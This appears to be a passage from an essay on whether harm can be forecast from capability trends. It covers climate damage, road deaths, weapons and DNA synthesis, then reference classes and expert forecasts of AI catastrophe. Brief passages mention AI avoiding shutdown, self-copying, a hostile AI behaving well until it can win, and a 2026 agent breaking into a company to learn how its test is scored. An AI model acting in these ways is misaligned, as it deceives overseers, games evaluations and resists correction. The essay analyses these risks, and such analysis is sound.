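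Forecasts based on this mechanism have done well. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Some of the others had the physics about right but assumed the wrong emissions, and when the researchers corrected for that, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

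The last link, from warming to damage, is by far the weakest. Many economists use a damage function, which gives the share of the world's output that is lost at each level of warming. William Nordhaus's 2016 version is

D = 0.00236 · T²

where T is warming in degrees Celsius. Martin Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), used a similar formula with an extra term that stays tiny until the warming is severe.

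| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |

The world has warmed by about 1.5°C so far, and at that level the two functions are practically identical. We therefore couldn't determine which is right at 6°C from any amount of data on today's climate. Weitzman chose the 50% figure, rather than measuring it, to show how much depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed.

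Economists also disagree about moderate warming. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner (2017) reviewed earlier estimates and estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 7% to 8%, excluding catastrophes. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel (2015) compared hot and cool years in 166 countries and estimated that unchecked warming would make average incomes 23% lower in 2100 than they would be without it.

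Much of this disagreement is about whether heat reduces the level of output or its growth rate. A 0.5% reduction in the level remains a 0.5% loss, but cutting annual growth by half a percentage point reduces output by about a third after 80 years. In *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (2021), Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 versions of the relationship between temperature and output. Many predicted held-out data about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. Among the best models in which temperature affects growth, estimates for 2100 ranged from an 84% loss of output to a 359% gain. The models in which it affects only the level centred on losses of 1% to 3%.

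Even a perfect estimate of harm from past weather might mislead, because people adapt. Alan Barreca and colleagues found that the effect of very hot days on deaths in the United States fell by about three quarters over the twentieth century, mostly because people bought air conditioners. To predict those deaths, a forecaster in 1930 who understood heatwaves perfectly would also have needed to predict the spread of air conditioning, including who could afford it.

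### Road traffic

Road deaths are a more favourable case, because there are so many of them. In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed published a formula for a country's yearly road deaths,

D = 0.0003 · (nP²)^(1/3)

where n is the number of vehicles and P is the population. If the number of vehicles rises eightfold and the population stays the same, deaths only double. Dividing both sides by n gives deaths per vehicle:

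D/n = 0.0003 · (P/n)^(2/3)

So as vehicles multiply, each one becomes less deadly. With eight times as many vehicles, deaths per vehicle fall by three quarters.

According to Broughton, in *Predictive models of road accident fatalities*, Smeed first derived the relation from figures for 1938, and his two papers covered 20 countries in 1930, 1938 and 1950. The relation became famous as "Smeed's law". Part of its success was arithmetical, however, because the number of vehicles appears on both sides of the second equation. Deaths per vehicle would fall as n rose even if vehicles had nothing to do with deaths, so the total number of deaths is a harder test of the law.

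| Country and year | Vehicles | Population | Formula | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1972 | 120 million | 210 million | 52,000 | 55,000 |
| Great Britain, 1966 | 13 million | 53 million | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| United States, 2019 | 276 million | 328 million | 93,000 | 36,000 |
| Great Britain, 2019 | 39 million | 65 million | 16,400 | 1,752 |

More than twenty years after Smeed published it, the formula was still accurate to within about 5% for the United States. But the two early rows are from years close to the peak of road deaths in each country. Deaths then fell while the number of vehicles kept rising, which can't happen under the formula. By 2019 it predicted more than nine times the actual number of deaths for Great Britain.

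In Smeed's formula, with a constant population, deaths per vehicle always fall at about two thirds of the rate at which vehicles increase. If vehicles increase by 6% a year, deaths per vehicle fall by about 4% and total deaths rise by about 2%. Total deaths fall only if the risk per vehicle falls faster than traffic grows. The National Academies suggest several reasons why this risk falls, including safer roads and vehicles, more skilled drivers, better regulation, and congestion that slows traffic.

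Road deaths could have peaked because traffic growth slowed while the risk per kilometre kept falling at the same rate, or because that risk began to fall faster. Elvik compared the two explanations using data from six countries, including Britain and the United States, and found more support for the second, which suggests that safety policy had become more effective. He warns countries where road deaths are still rising not to expect a peak without effective safety policies.

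*Smeed's law, seat belts and the emperor's new clothes* argues that safer vehicles can't explain the falling death rates that Smeed's formula describes, because the formula also fits different countries in the same year, when they can all buy similar cars. It instead favours the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept, so a driver with a seat belt may drive faster. That theory could explain why some safety measures have less effect than expected. It less easily explains why deaths in Britain fell by more than three quarters while the number of vehicles tripled, unless people also came to accept much less risk. In that case, a forecaster would have to predict how much risk people will accept.

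Smeed's formula was a trend in Popper's sense, and it lasted only as long as the conditions behind it. Over short periods, road deaths remain very predictable. If about 1,750 people die in a year and the accidents are roughly independent, chance alone will usually change the next year's total by less than 5%. But in 2020, British road deaths fell by 17%, to 1,460, because the pandemic kept people at home.

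### Weapons

Weapons are designed to cause harm, so one might expect the link between capability and harm to be unusually direct. In *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980), Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer and military historian, scored each weapon by how many people it could disable in an hour if they stood packed together in front of it. He multiplied the weapon's rate of fire by the number of people each strike could hit and the chance that a hit would disable someone, then adjusted for range, accuracy and reliability.

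By this measure, swords and other hand weapons scored 23, an eighteenth-century musket 43, a First World War machine gun about 3,500, and the French 75 mm field gun nearly 390,000. In Dupuy's data, however, the share of men lost per day of battle fell. Seventeenth-century armies often lost well over a tenth of their men in a day, but by the Second World War the usual daily loss was a few per cent or less. Someone who knew only the weapons' scores might have expected battles to become thousands of times deadlier.

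His main explanation was that soldiers spread out. He estimated that an army of 100,000 men occupied about one square kilometre in ancient times, 20 in Napoleon's day, 250 in the First World War and 2,750 in the Second. Napoleon's soldiers had about 200 square metres each, so a shell that disabled everyone within an area of 1,000 square metres would disable five of them. In the Second World War, each soldier had about 27,500 square metres, and it would take about 27 such shells to disable one man. To disable as many men as it did in Napoleon's day, a shell would have to cover an area nearly 140 times as large.

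Armies didn't always adapt in time. Dupuy thought the rifles of the mid-nineteenth century were an exception to the falling casualty rates, because commanders kept using close formations suited to older muskets. In a single day in August 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died attacking in the open against machine guns and modern artillery. Within months both sides were in trenches. This episode supports Dupuy's explanation better than the long-run figures do, because tactics changed between August and December while the weapons hardly did.

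The long-run figures have serious limits. Early chroniclers often guessed or exaggerated the size of armies. Historians also know more about large, bloody battles than about skirmishes, so early casualty rates may be too high. Dupuy's areas are rough averages for whole periods. Lethality and dispersal both rose over four centuries, but so did many other things that might have protected soldiers, such as the share of an army that worked behind the front.

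A daily rate also leaves out how long battles last. An army that loses 20% of its men in one day at Waterloo has finished fighting by evening, while one that loses 1% of its remaining men each day for 100 days loses 63% in total. The two world wars killed far more people than Napoleon's wars, even though a day at the front was usually less deadly. Many of the dead were civilians, who couldn't spread out across the countryside.

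That last problem is much worse for nuclear weapons. Dupuy gave a 20-kiloton bomb a score of about 49 million, more than 100 times that of the French field gun. If such a bomb killed everyone in an area of five square kilometres, it would kill about 180 soldiers at Second World War spacing, or 50,000 people in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. The single bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

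Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, even though the world's stockpile rose to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to about 12,000. The harm depended on what a few governments decided, and the size and number of the weapons are weak evidence of that. If one of those governments had decided differently, the weapons could have killed more people in a day than any army in history.

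### DNA sequencing and synthesis

In 2003 the physicist Rob Carlson published *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies*, which plotted improvements in reading (sequencing) and writing (synthesising) DNA. The pace was similar to that of computer chips, and others later named such plots "Carlson curves". The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022.

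The cost did not fall steadily between those two figures. Between 2001 and late 2007, it dropped to about $7 million, halving roughly every 19 months. At that pace, it would have reached about $1.3 million four years later, but it reached about $8,000 because laboratories had switched to a new kind of machine. The price of synthetic genes fell much less, from around $10 per base (one unit of DNA) in 2000 to around 10 cents by the late 2010s.

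Synthesis matters more for weapons, because someone who can synthesize a virus's DNA doesn't need a sample of the virus. At those prices, the DNA for a virus with 7,500 bases, about the length of polio's genome, would have cost $75,000 in 2000 and $750 in 2020. Carlson warned that powerful tools would soon reach amateurs as well as professionals, with a risk of "mischief or mistake". But he doubted that bans would help, since they might create a black market, and preferred an open research community that could notice and respond to problems.

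Others made more definite forecasts. In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees bet that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020. In *World at Risk* (2008), a commission set up by the US Congress said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

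Scientists have shown that part of the link between capability and harm is real. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2017 a Canadian team reported making horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, for about $100,000. Both teams were experienced virologists, so their success didn't show whether an amateur could do the same or would want to.

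No biological attack with mass casualties has followed. The known attacks and attempts had little to do with the price of DNA. A religious group in Oregon poisoned 751 people with salmonella in 1984, and nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s but failed with anthrax and botulinum toxin, and turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender worked at an American biodefence laboratory. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such programmes struggle mostly because practical skills are hard to pass on and people are hard to organise. These forecasts are also hard to test. Covid-19 killed millions, but it counts towards Rees's bet only if it came from a laboratory, and nobody has established whether it did.

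It would be a mistake to conclude from the absence of an attack that the danger is negligible. A rare event usually doesn't happen, whichever of several very different probabilities is correct:

| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of none in 23 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.6% |

The 23 years since Carlson's paper are strong evidence against a yearly chance of 20%, and so against the most alarming predictions, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. Someone who had thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 55%.

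A growing risk is just as hard to detect. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack was 0.1% in 2003 and doubled every five years as the tools became cheaper. It would now be 1.6%, but there would still have been an 88% chance of no attack over the whole period. The record so far would therefore probably look the same whether the curves were a good warning or a poor one.

Small attacks are also weak evidence about large ones. We can learn about large asteroids from the many small ones because the same process sends both toward Earth. But a salmonella outbreak that ends when people stop eating at a salad bar is poor evidence about a virus that spreads from person to person.

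### What made harm predictable

Climate scientists could predict temperatures beyond those on record because they knew how carbon dioxide traps heat and could check their models against later warming. Economists can't predict the damage from 6°C of warming in the same way, because several formulas fit the experience so far and they have no theory for choosing among them.

Forecasters could measure how often harm occurs when they had many small events to count, as with asteroids, valves and road accidents. But this worked only if the small events came from the same process as the large ones. For example, forecasters could not estimate how often a flood would break twelve generators at once by counting generators that broke one at a time.

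Stable behaviour mattered because harm usually depends on what people do. Asteroids don't respond to forecasts, and short-term forecasts of road deaths work because drivers behave much the same from one year to the next. Over decades, however, people redesigned roads, bought air conditioners and spread out on the battlefield, and forecasts that left out those changes failed even when they got the technology right. Each of these conditions made some harm predictable, but none was enough for every forecast. Smeed had data on tens of thousands of deaths, and his formula still failed once road safety improved faster than car ownership grew.

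## Arguing from past cases and from the absence of catastrophe

An insurer estimates how likely a house is to burn down by counting fires in similar houses. Some forecasters try to estimate the risk from highly capable AI the same way, by counting how many past events like its arrival ended in catastrophe. A good count would provide an estimate of how dangerous such AI would be, which a capability trend can't. But people disagree about which past events resemble the arrival of such AI.

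### One event, many classes

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster counts. Every event belongs to many reference classes, and an outcome that is common in one may be rare in another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a rodeo that most of the crowd entered without paying. Suppose, changing their numbers slightly, that 20 of the 1,000 people there paid. Ten of the crowd are former scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is both a Canadian and a former scout. The chance that he paid is 2% if we class him with the whole crowd, 67% if we class him with the Canadians and 90% if we class him with the scouts. The narrowest class, Canadian former scouts, doesn't help because Alfred is its only member.

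The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as the one that treats it as a frequency. If a probability is a share of equally possible cases, somebody has to decide how to divide up the cases. If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, it depends on which evidence we include. If it is the physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, we have to decide which of Alfred's features belong to the set-up.

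Some philosophers treat a probability as a person's degree of confidence and require only that her probabilities be consistent with each other. This avoids the problem, but it lets her choose any probability for Alfred, such as 2% or 90%, so it gives her no guidance. If they add that her confidence should match known frequencies, she again has to choose which class to put Alfred in. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. The chance that Alfred paid has a definite value only once we say what we are taking as given, such as that he was a scout.

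Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions at once. Suppose one computer model gives each of 1,000 hospital patients a 30% chance of returning within twelve weeks, and another gives each a 10% chance. If the hospital waits and finds that 290 of the patients returned, the second model was wrong about that group, and its makers can correct it. But humanity will have only one first encounter with highly capable AI, so nobody can settle a disagreement about it by counting outcomes across many cases.

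### Is there any class for AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no class of past events is usable for estimating the risk of extinction by AI, which they call "an event like no other". They say that how well past events match a new one is a matter of degree. Coin tosses closely resemble earlier coin tosses. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. Greece leaving the euro would have been harder to classify, since one could compare it to failed negotiations or to forced currency conversions. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of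 it.

They also doubt that a forecaster's track record can help. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second on a standard scoring rule. So a good record on elections might conceal a habit of turning one-in-a-million risks into 1% risks. A test of only rare events would reveal the habit much sooner. If someone correctly rates 300 unrelated events at 1% each, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen. But someone who is good at judging the risk of a dam failure may still be bad at judging the risk from AI.

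Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that many important risks lack a clear reference class and people have to judge them anyway. One of her examples is the risk of nuclear weapons being used in Ukraine. The physicist James Acton compared estimating that risk to predicting a present-day American presidential election using only the results from before 1804. Hickman also points out that words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use, are estimates too, and that readers interpret them very differently.

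Numerical forecasts also make it easier to follow changes in opinion. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34%. The figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. But those forecasters could see troops gathering at a border, and they learned within weeks whether they were right.

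Hickman's best example is a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her case, because someone who had said only "very unlikely" couldn't have found the mistake.

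Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts also apply to their own conclusions. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that one can judge whether a policy helps without knowing the overall risk, but they would still need an argument about that policy.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

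In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried out several classes to see what each would imply. He was looking for a prior, a starting estimate that a forecaster then adjusts for other evidence. His priors for human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. The individual classes varied even more. These are some of his fifty-year estimates:

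| AI classed with | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Newly dominant species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

Some of these classes measure something quite different from extinction. A car recall, for example, means the manufacturer found a serious defect, but the defect may not have killed anybody. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly dominant species, then to known extinction threats, and considers the exercise rough.

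The same extinction record gives very different frequencies depending on which species count as newly intelligent. About half of all large animal species died out after people arrived, so if humans are the only newly intelligent species, the frequency of extinction is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

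He also looked at mammals that people introduced to new places. Each new species of predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters had no measurable effect. So if AI is like an invasive species, its danger depends on how it behaves as well as what it can do.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Across all his fifty-year classes, an ordinary weighted average gives a 3.75% chance of extinction, while a geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.03%. The results differ because high estimates dominate an ordinary average and very low ones can greatly reduce a geometric one. For example, the ordinary average of 50% and 0.5% is about 25%, but their geometric average is 6.6%.

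Critics call this sort of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with its own favourite. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results shows which ones a person has to rely on to get a high or a low number. A prior of 30% can't come from asteroids or from his estimates for inventions, but it could come from what people did to mammoths. He also found that superhuman AI was more likely to take control of resources than to cause extinction. His priors for its share of the resources now available to people ranged from 5% to 60%.

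The spread in these priors also shows how strong other evidence would have to be to bring people into agreement. Suppose researchers find something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A person who starts at 1 in 6 should move to 67%, but one who starts at 1 in 10,000 should move only to 0.1%. A capability trend may not reduce this disagreement at all, since most of these priors already assume that superhuman AI exists.

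### The outside view

Psychologists have good reasons to recommend that forecasters start from past cases. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains that the inside view predicts from the details of a problem, while the outside view predicts from what happened in similar situations. Its example comes from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Kahneman's team expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years, but it took eight. After the team made its estimate, one member remembered that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years.

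The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested a reference class for events that don't seem to have one. It would contain every event that somebody predicted while claiming it was unprecedented, and we could count how many came true. Yudkowsky answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that if a class isn't obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. Hanson's class would probably contain the first aeroplane, perpetual motion machines and the Second Coming, so the share of predictions that came true would depend heavily on how many prophets and inventors the compiler included.

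In a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected to people who say "outside view" to end an argument. He thinks the outside view works for questions such as how late someone will finish their Christmas shopping, because one Christmas is much like another. But if a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, he thinks the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. AI differs that much from the cases in each of Freitas-Groff's classes. Yudkowsky's own comparison of AI training to evolution has the same problem, though he doesn't present it as an outside view.

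Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". He had heard it used for counting past cases, extending trends, deferring to experts, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. Studies like Kahneman's support only the first. The ambiguity matters here because one person may take the outside view by extending METR's curve, and another by observing that no technology has yet destroyed humanity. One reader replied that people usually make clear what they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough.

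### No technology has destroyed us yet

That humanity has survived every invention so far is also a regular trend, and a much longer one than the trend in AI capability. Suppose that each threatening invention has the same unknown chance of ending humanity, independently of the others. A forecaster begins by spreading her belief over the possible values of that chance. A common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which gives extra weight to values near 0 and near 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution has an average of a/(a + b), and each harmless invention adds 1 to b. After n harmless inventions, her estimate for the next one is therefore

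0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + n) = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 5% after nine harmless inventions and 0.5% after 99, so it depends on how many inventions she counts, and there is no definitive list. Freitas-Groff got 5.0% when he grouped threatening inventions into broad categories, equivalent to a count of nine, and 0.6% when he counted inventions separately, equivalent to about 81. A third method gave 6.3%, equivalent to about seven.

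The count matters so much because this method treats AI as a single new invention. If the forecaster instead counts each AI model as a separate case, and 300 have been harmless, her estimate for the next model is only 0.17%. But the formula also gives about a 29% chance that at least one of the next 300 models ends humanity. It gives about the same chance for the next nine inventions after nine harmless ones.

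A figure that high comes mostly from the prior. Before any evidence, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives the first invention a 50% chance of ending humanity, which is hard to take seriously. With a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, the forecaster starts at 1% and falls to 0.1% after nine harmless inventions. Freitas-Groff admits that his estimates depend heavily on the prior and suggests treating them as something like an upper limit. Nine harmless inventions rule out very high risks, but not moderate ones. If each invention had a 40% chance of killing everybody, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving all nine. At 10% each, it would have had a 39% chance.

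These calculations also assume that the next invention resembles the earlier ones. Bertrand Russell questioned such assumptions in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. If the chicken used the formula above, then after 199 safe visits it would give the next one a 0.25% chance of being fatal. Its estimate would fall with each safe visit and be lowest on the morning it died. To correct the mistake, the chicken would have needed to know what happened to older chickens.

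The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that any record fits more than one pattern. His example used an invented word, "grue". With a modern date, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2031 will be blue.

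The record of past inventions presents the same choice. It fits both "inventions don't destroy humanity" and "inventions don't destroy humanity unless they are much cleverer than people", because nobody has built one that clever. Goodman's answer was to prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions, which favours "green" over "grue" and probably favours the simpler rule about inventions. But greater-than-human intelligence isn't an arbitrary dividing line like the year 2030, because people have kept inventions under control partly by being cleverer than those inventions. That is a reason to expect that the pattern might change at that point. Whether it is a good enough reason depends on the arguments about goals and safeguards, which the record can't settle.

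### What survivors can't observe

Another problem with the record of survival is that if an invention had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it. Any civilisation that looks back at its own history will find no extinctions, however dangerous that history was.

A record without catastrophe is still some evidence of safety, although some people conclude that it is worthless. Suppose 2,000 planets each develop nine threatening inventions. On half of the planets, each invention has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and on the other half the chance is 0.1%. About 10 of the dangerous planets and 991 of the safe ones survive. All the survivors see the same clean record, but about 99% of them live on safe planets. Survivors who know that half the planets were safe at the start should therefore be fairly confident that theirs is one of them.

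The conclusion is less clear if there is only one planet and nobody knows how dangerous it is. The philosopher John Leslie compared this to being a prisoner before a firing squad of fifty marksmen who all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. An opponent might reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas most people alive today were born after the invention of nuclear weapons. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence in such cases.

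The problem also affects only disasters that leave no observers. If a technology had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it. The Second World War, with its tanks, bombers and atomic bombs, killed about 3% of the world's population. The absence of anything much worse is therefore evidence about the risk of very large disasters. It is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, especially for someone who expects a hostile AI system to behave well until it can win.

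For natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, humanity's record of survival is long enough to be useful. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall note that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. They also compared their results with the lifespans of other species, whose extinctions people can observe, and concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to have distorted the results much. But people had no gunpowder or computers for nearly all of those 200,000 years, so their survival is little evidence about the risk from dangerous inventions.

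### The population bomb

Sceptics can also cite failed predictions of disaster based on growth curves. The best-known is in *The Population Bomb* (1968), where the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that the world's population was doubling about every 35 years and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He was roughly right about the growth, as the population rose from about 3.5 billion when he wrote to 7 billion in 2011. But the famines of the 1970s killed millions, not hundreds of millions. Farmers had begun to plant new kinds of wheat and rice that produced far more grain, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

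Ehrlich's mistake is a fair warning against inferring catastrophe from a capability trend alone. Population kept growing for decades, as he expected, but the disaster he predicted didn't happen because he had underestimated how fast food production could grow.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper, and let Paul Ehrlich choose which ones. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five adjusted prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

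Simon was lucky with his dates, though people often treat his win as a victory for optimism in general. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. That isn't strong evidence for Ehrlich either, because the periods overlap. A single war or boom can decide the result in several of them, and the last century contains only about ten that don't overlap.

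In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including rising temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He compared their offer to betting on the condition of a running track rather than on how well the athletes perform. Each side could have won a bet on its own measures, since over the next ten years the world grew warmer and people lived longer.

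We can't infer from Ehrlich's failed prediction how often such predictions fail. People remember it partly because it was so wrong, while a warning that came true tends to be remembered as part of the disaster's history, like the early forecasts of Covid-19 cases. A record of human extinction predictions could never include a correct one, because nobody would be left to record it. To estimate the failure rate fairly for smaller disasters, we would need a list of predictions that somebody compiled before knowing the outcomes.

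## What forecasters expect when capability is held fixed

Participants in forecasting tournaments record their probabilities before they know the outcomes. Nobody kept such a record for predictions like Ehrlich's. Some forecasting studies also collect separate forecasts of capability and harm, so we can see how much people who expect similarly capable AI disagree about the damage it will do.

### Similar machines, different futures

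In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict important events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had eleven domain experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the results in 2025.

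Both groups expected powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. But the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by then at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%.

If such a catastrophe can happen only after powerful AI arrives, dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives the risk once powerful AI exists. This is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, though dividing one median by another is only approximate. If both groups became certain that powerful AI was coming, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the gap between the groups would widen slightly.

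According to the Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe meant only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This excludes a future in which people live comfortably but AI systems hold all the power, which Carlsmith might count as a catastrophe. The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. So the sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well, but they expected serious harm to come later or to leave more survivors.

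Three of the groups' main disagreements were about the later premises of the argument for catastrophe: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

The concerned participants and sceptics agreed on "powerful AI", but they disagreed about later capability, including how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field. Asked when AI would have at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage.

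These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this might be because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

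### What would change their minds

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. Progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, didn't seem to be a strong crux. Both groups already expected powerful AI, so more progress would do little to change their estimates.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments typically didn't persuade the sceptics, but a demonstration of such abilities would make them more worried. If nobody had found these abilities by 2030, the concerned group would be less worried, because AI would have improved for years without acquiring them.

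The Forecasting Research Institute gives examples of how far a good crux could move a forecaster's estimate. A sceptic initially puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming event. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if the event happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. His estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't.

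But even the METR question would do little to bring the two sides together, shrinking the expected gap for the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Eight weeks of discussion also changed little, with the sceptics moving from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said it was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason that concerns how people respond to AI rather than what AI can do.

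The break-ins of 2026 come closer than any benchmark score to what the sceptics asked for. But an agent that breaks into a company to find out how its test is scored hasn't shown that it can copy itself and resist shutdown.

### How accurate were the forecasters?

The collaboration followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

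| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups of forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

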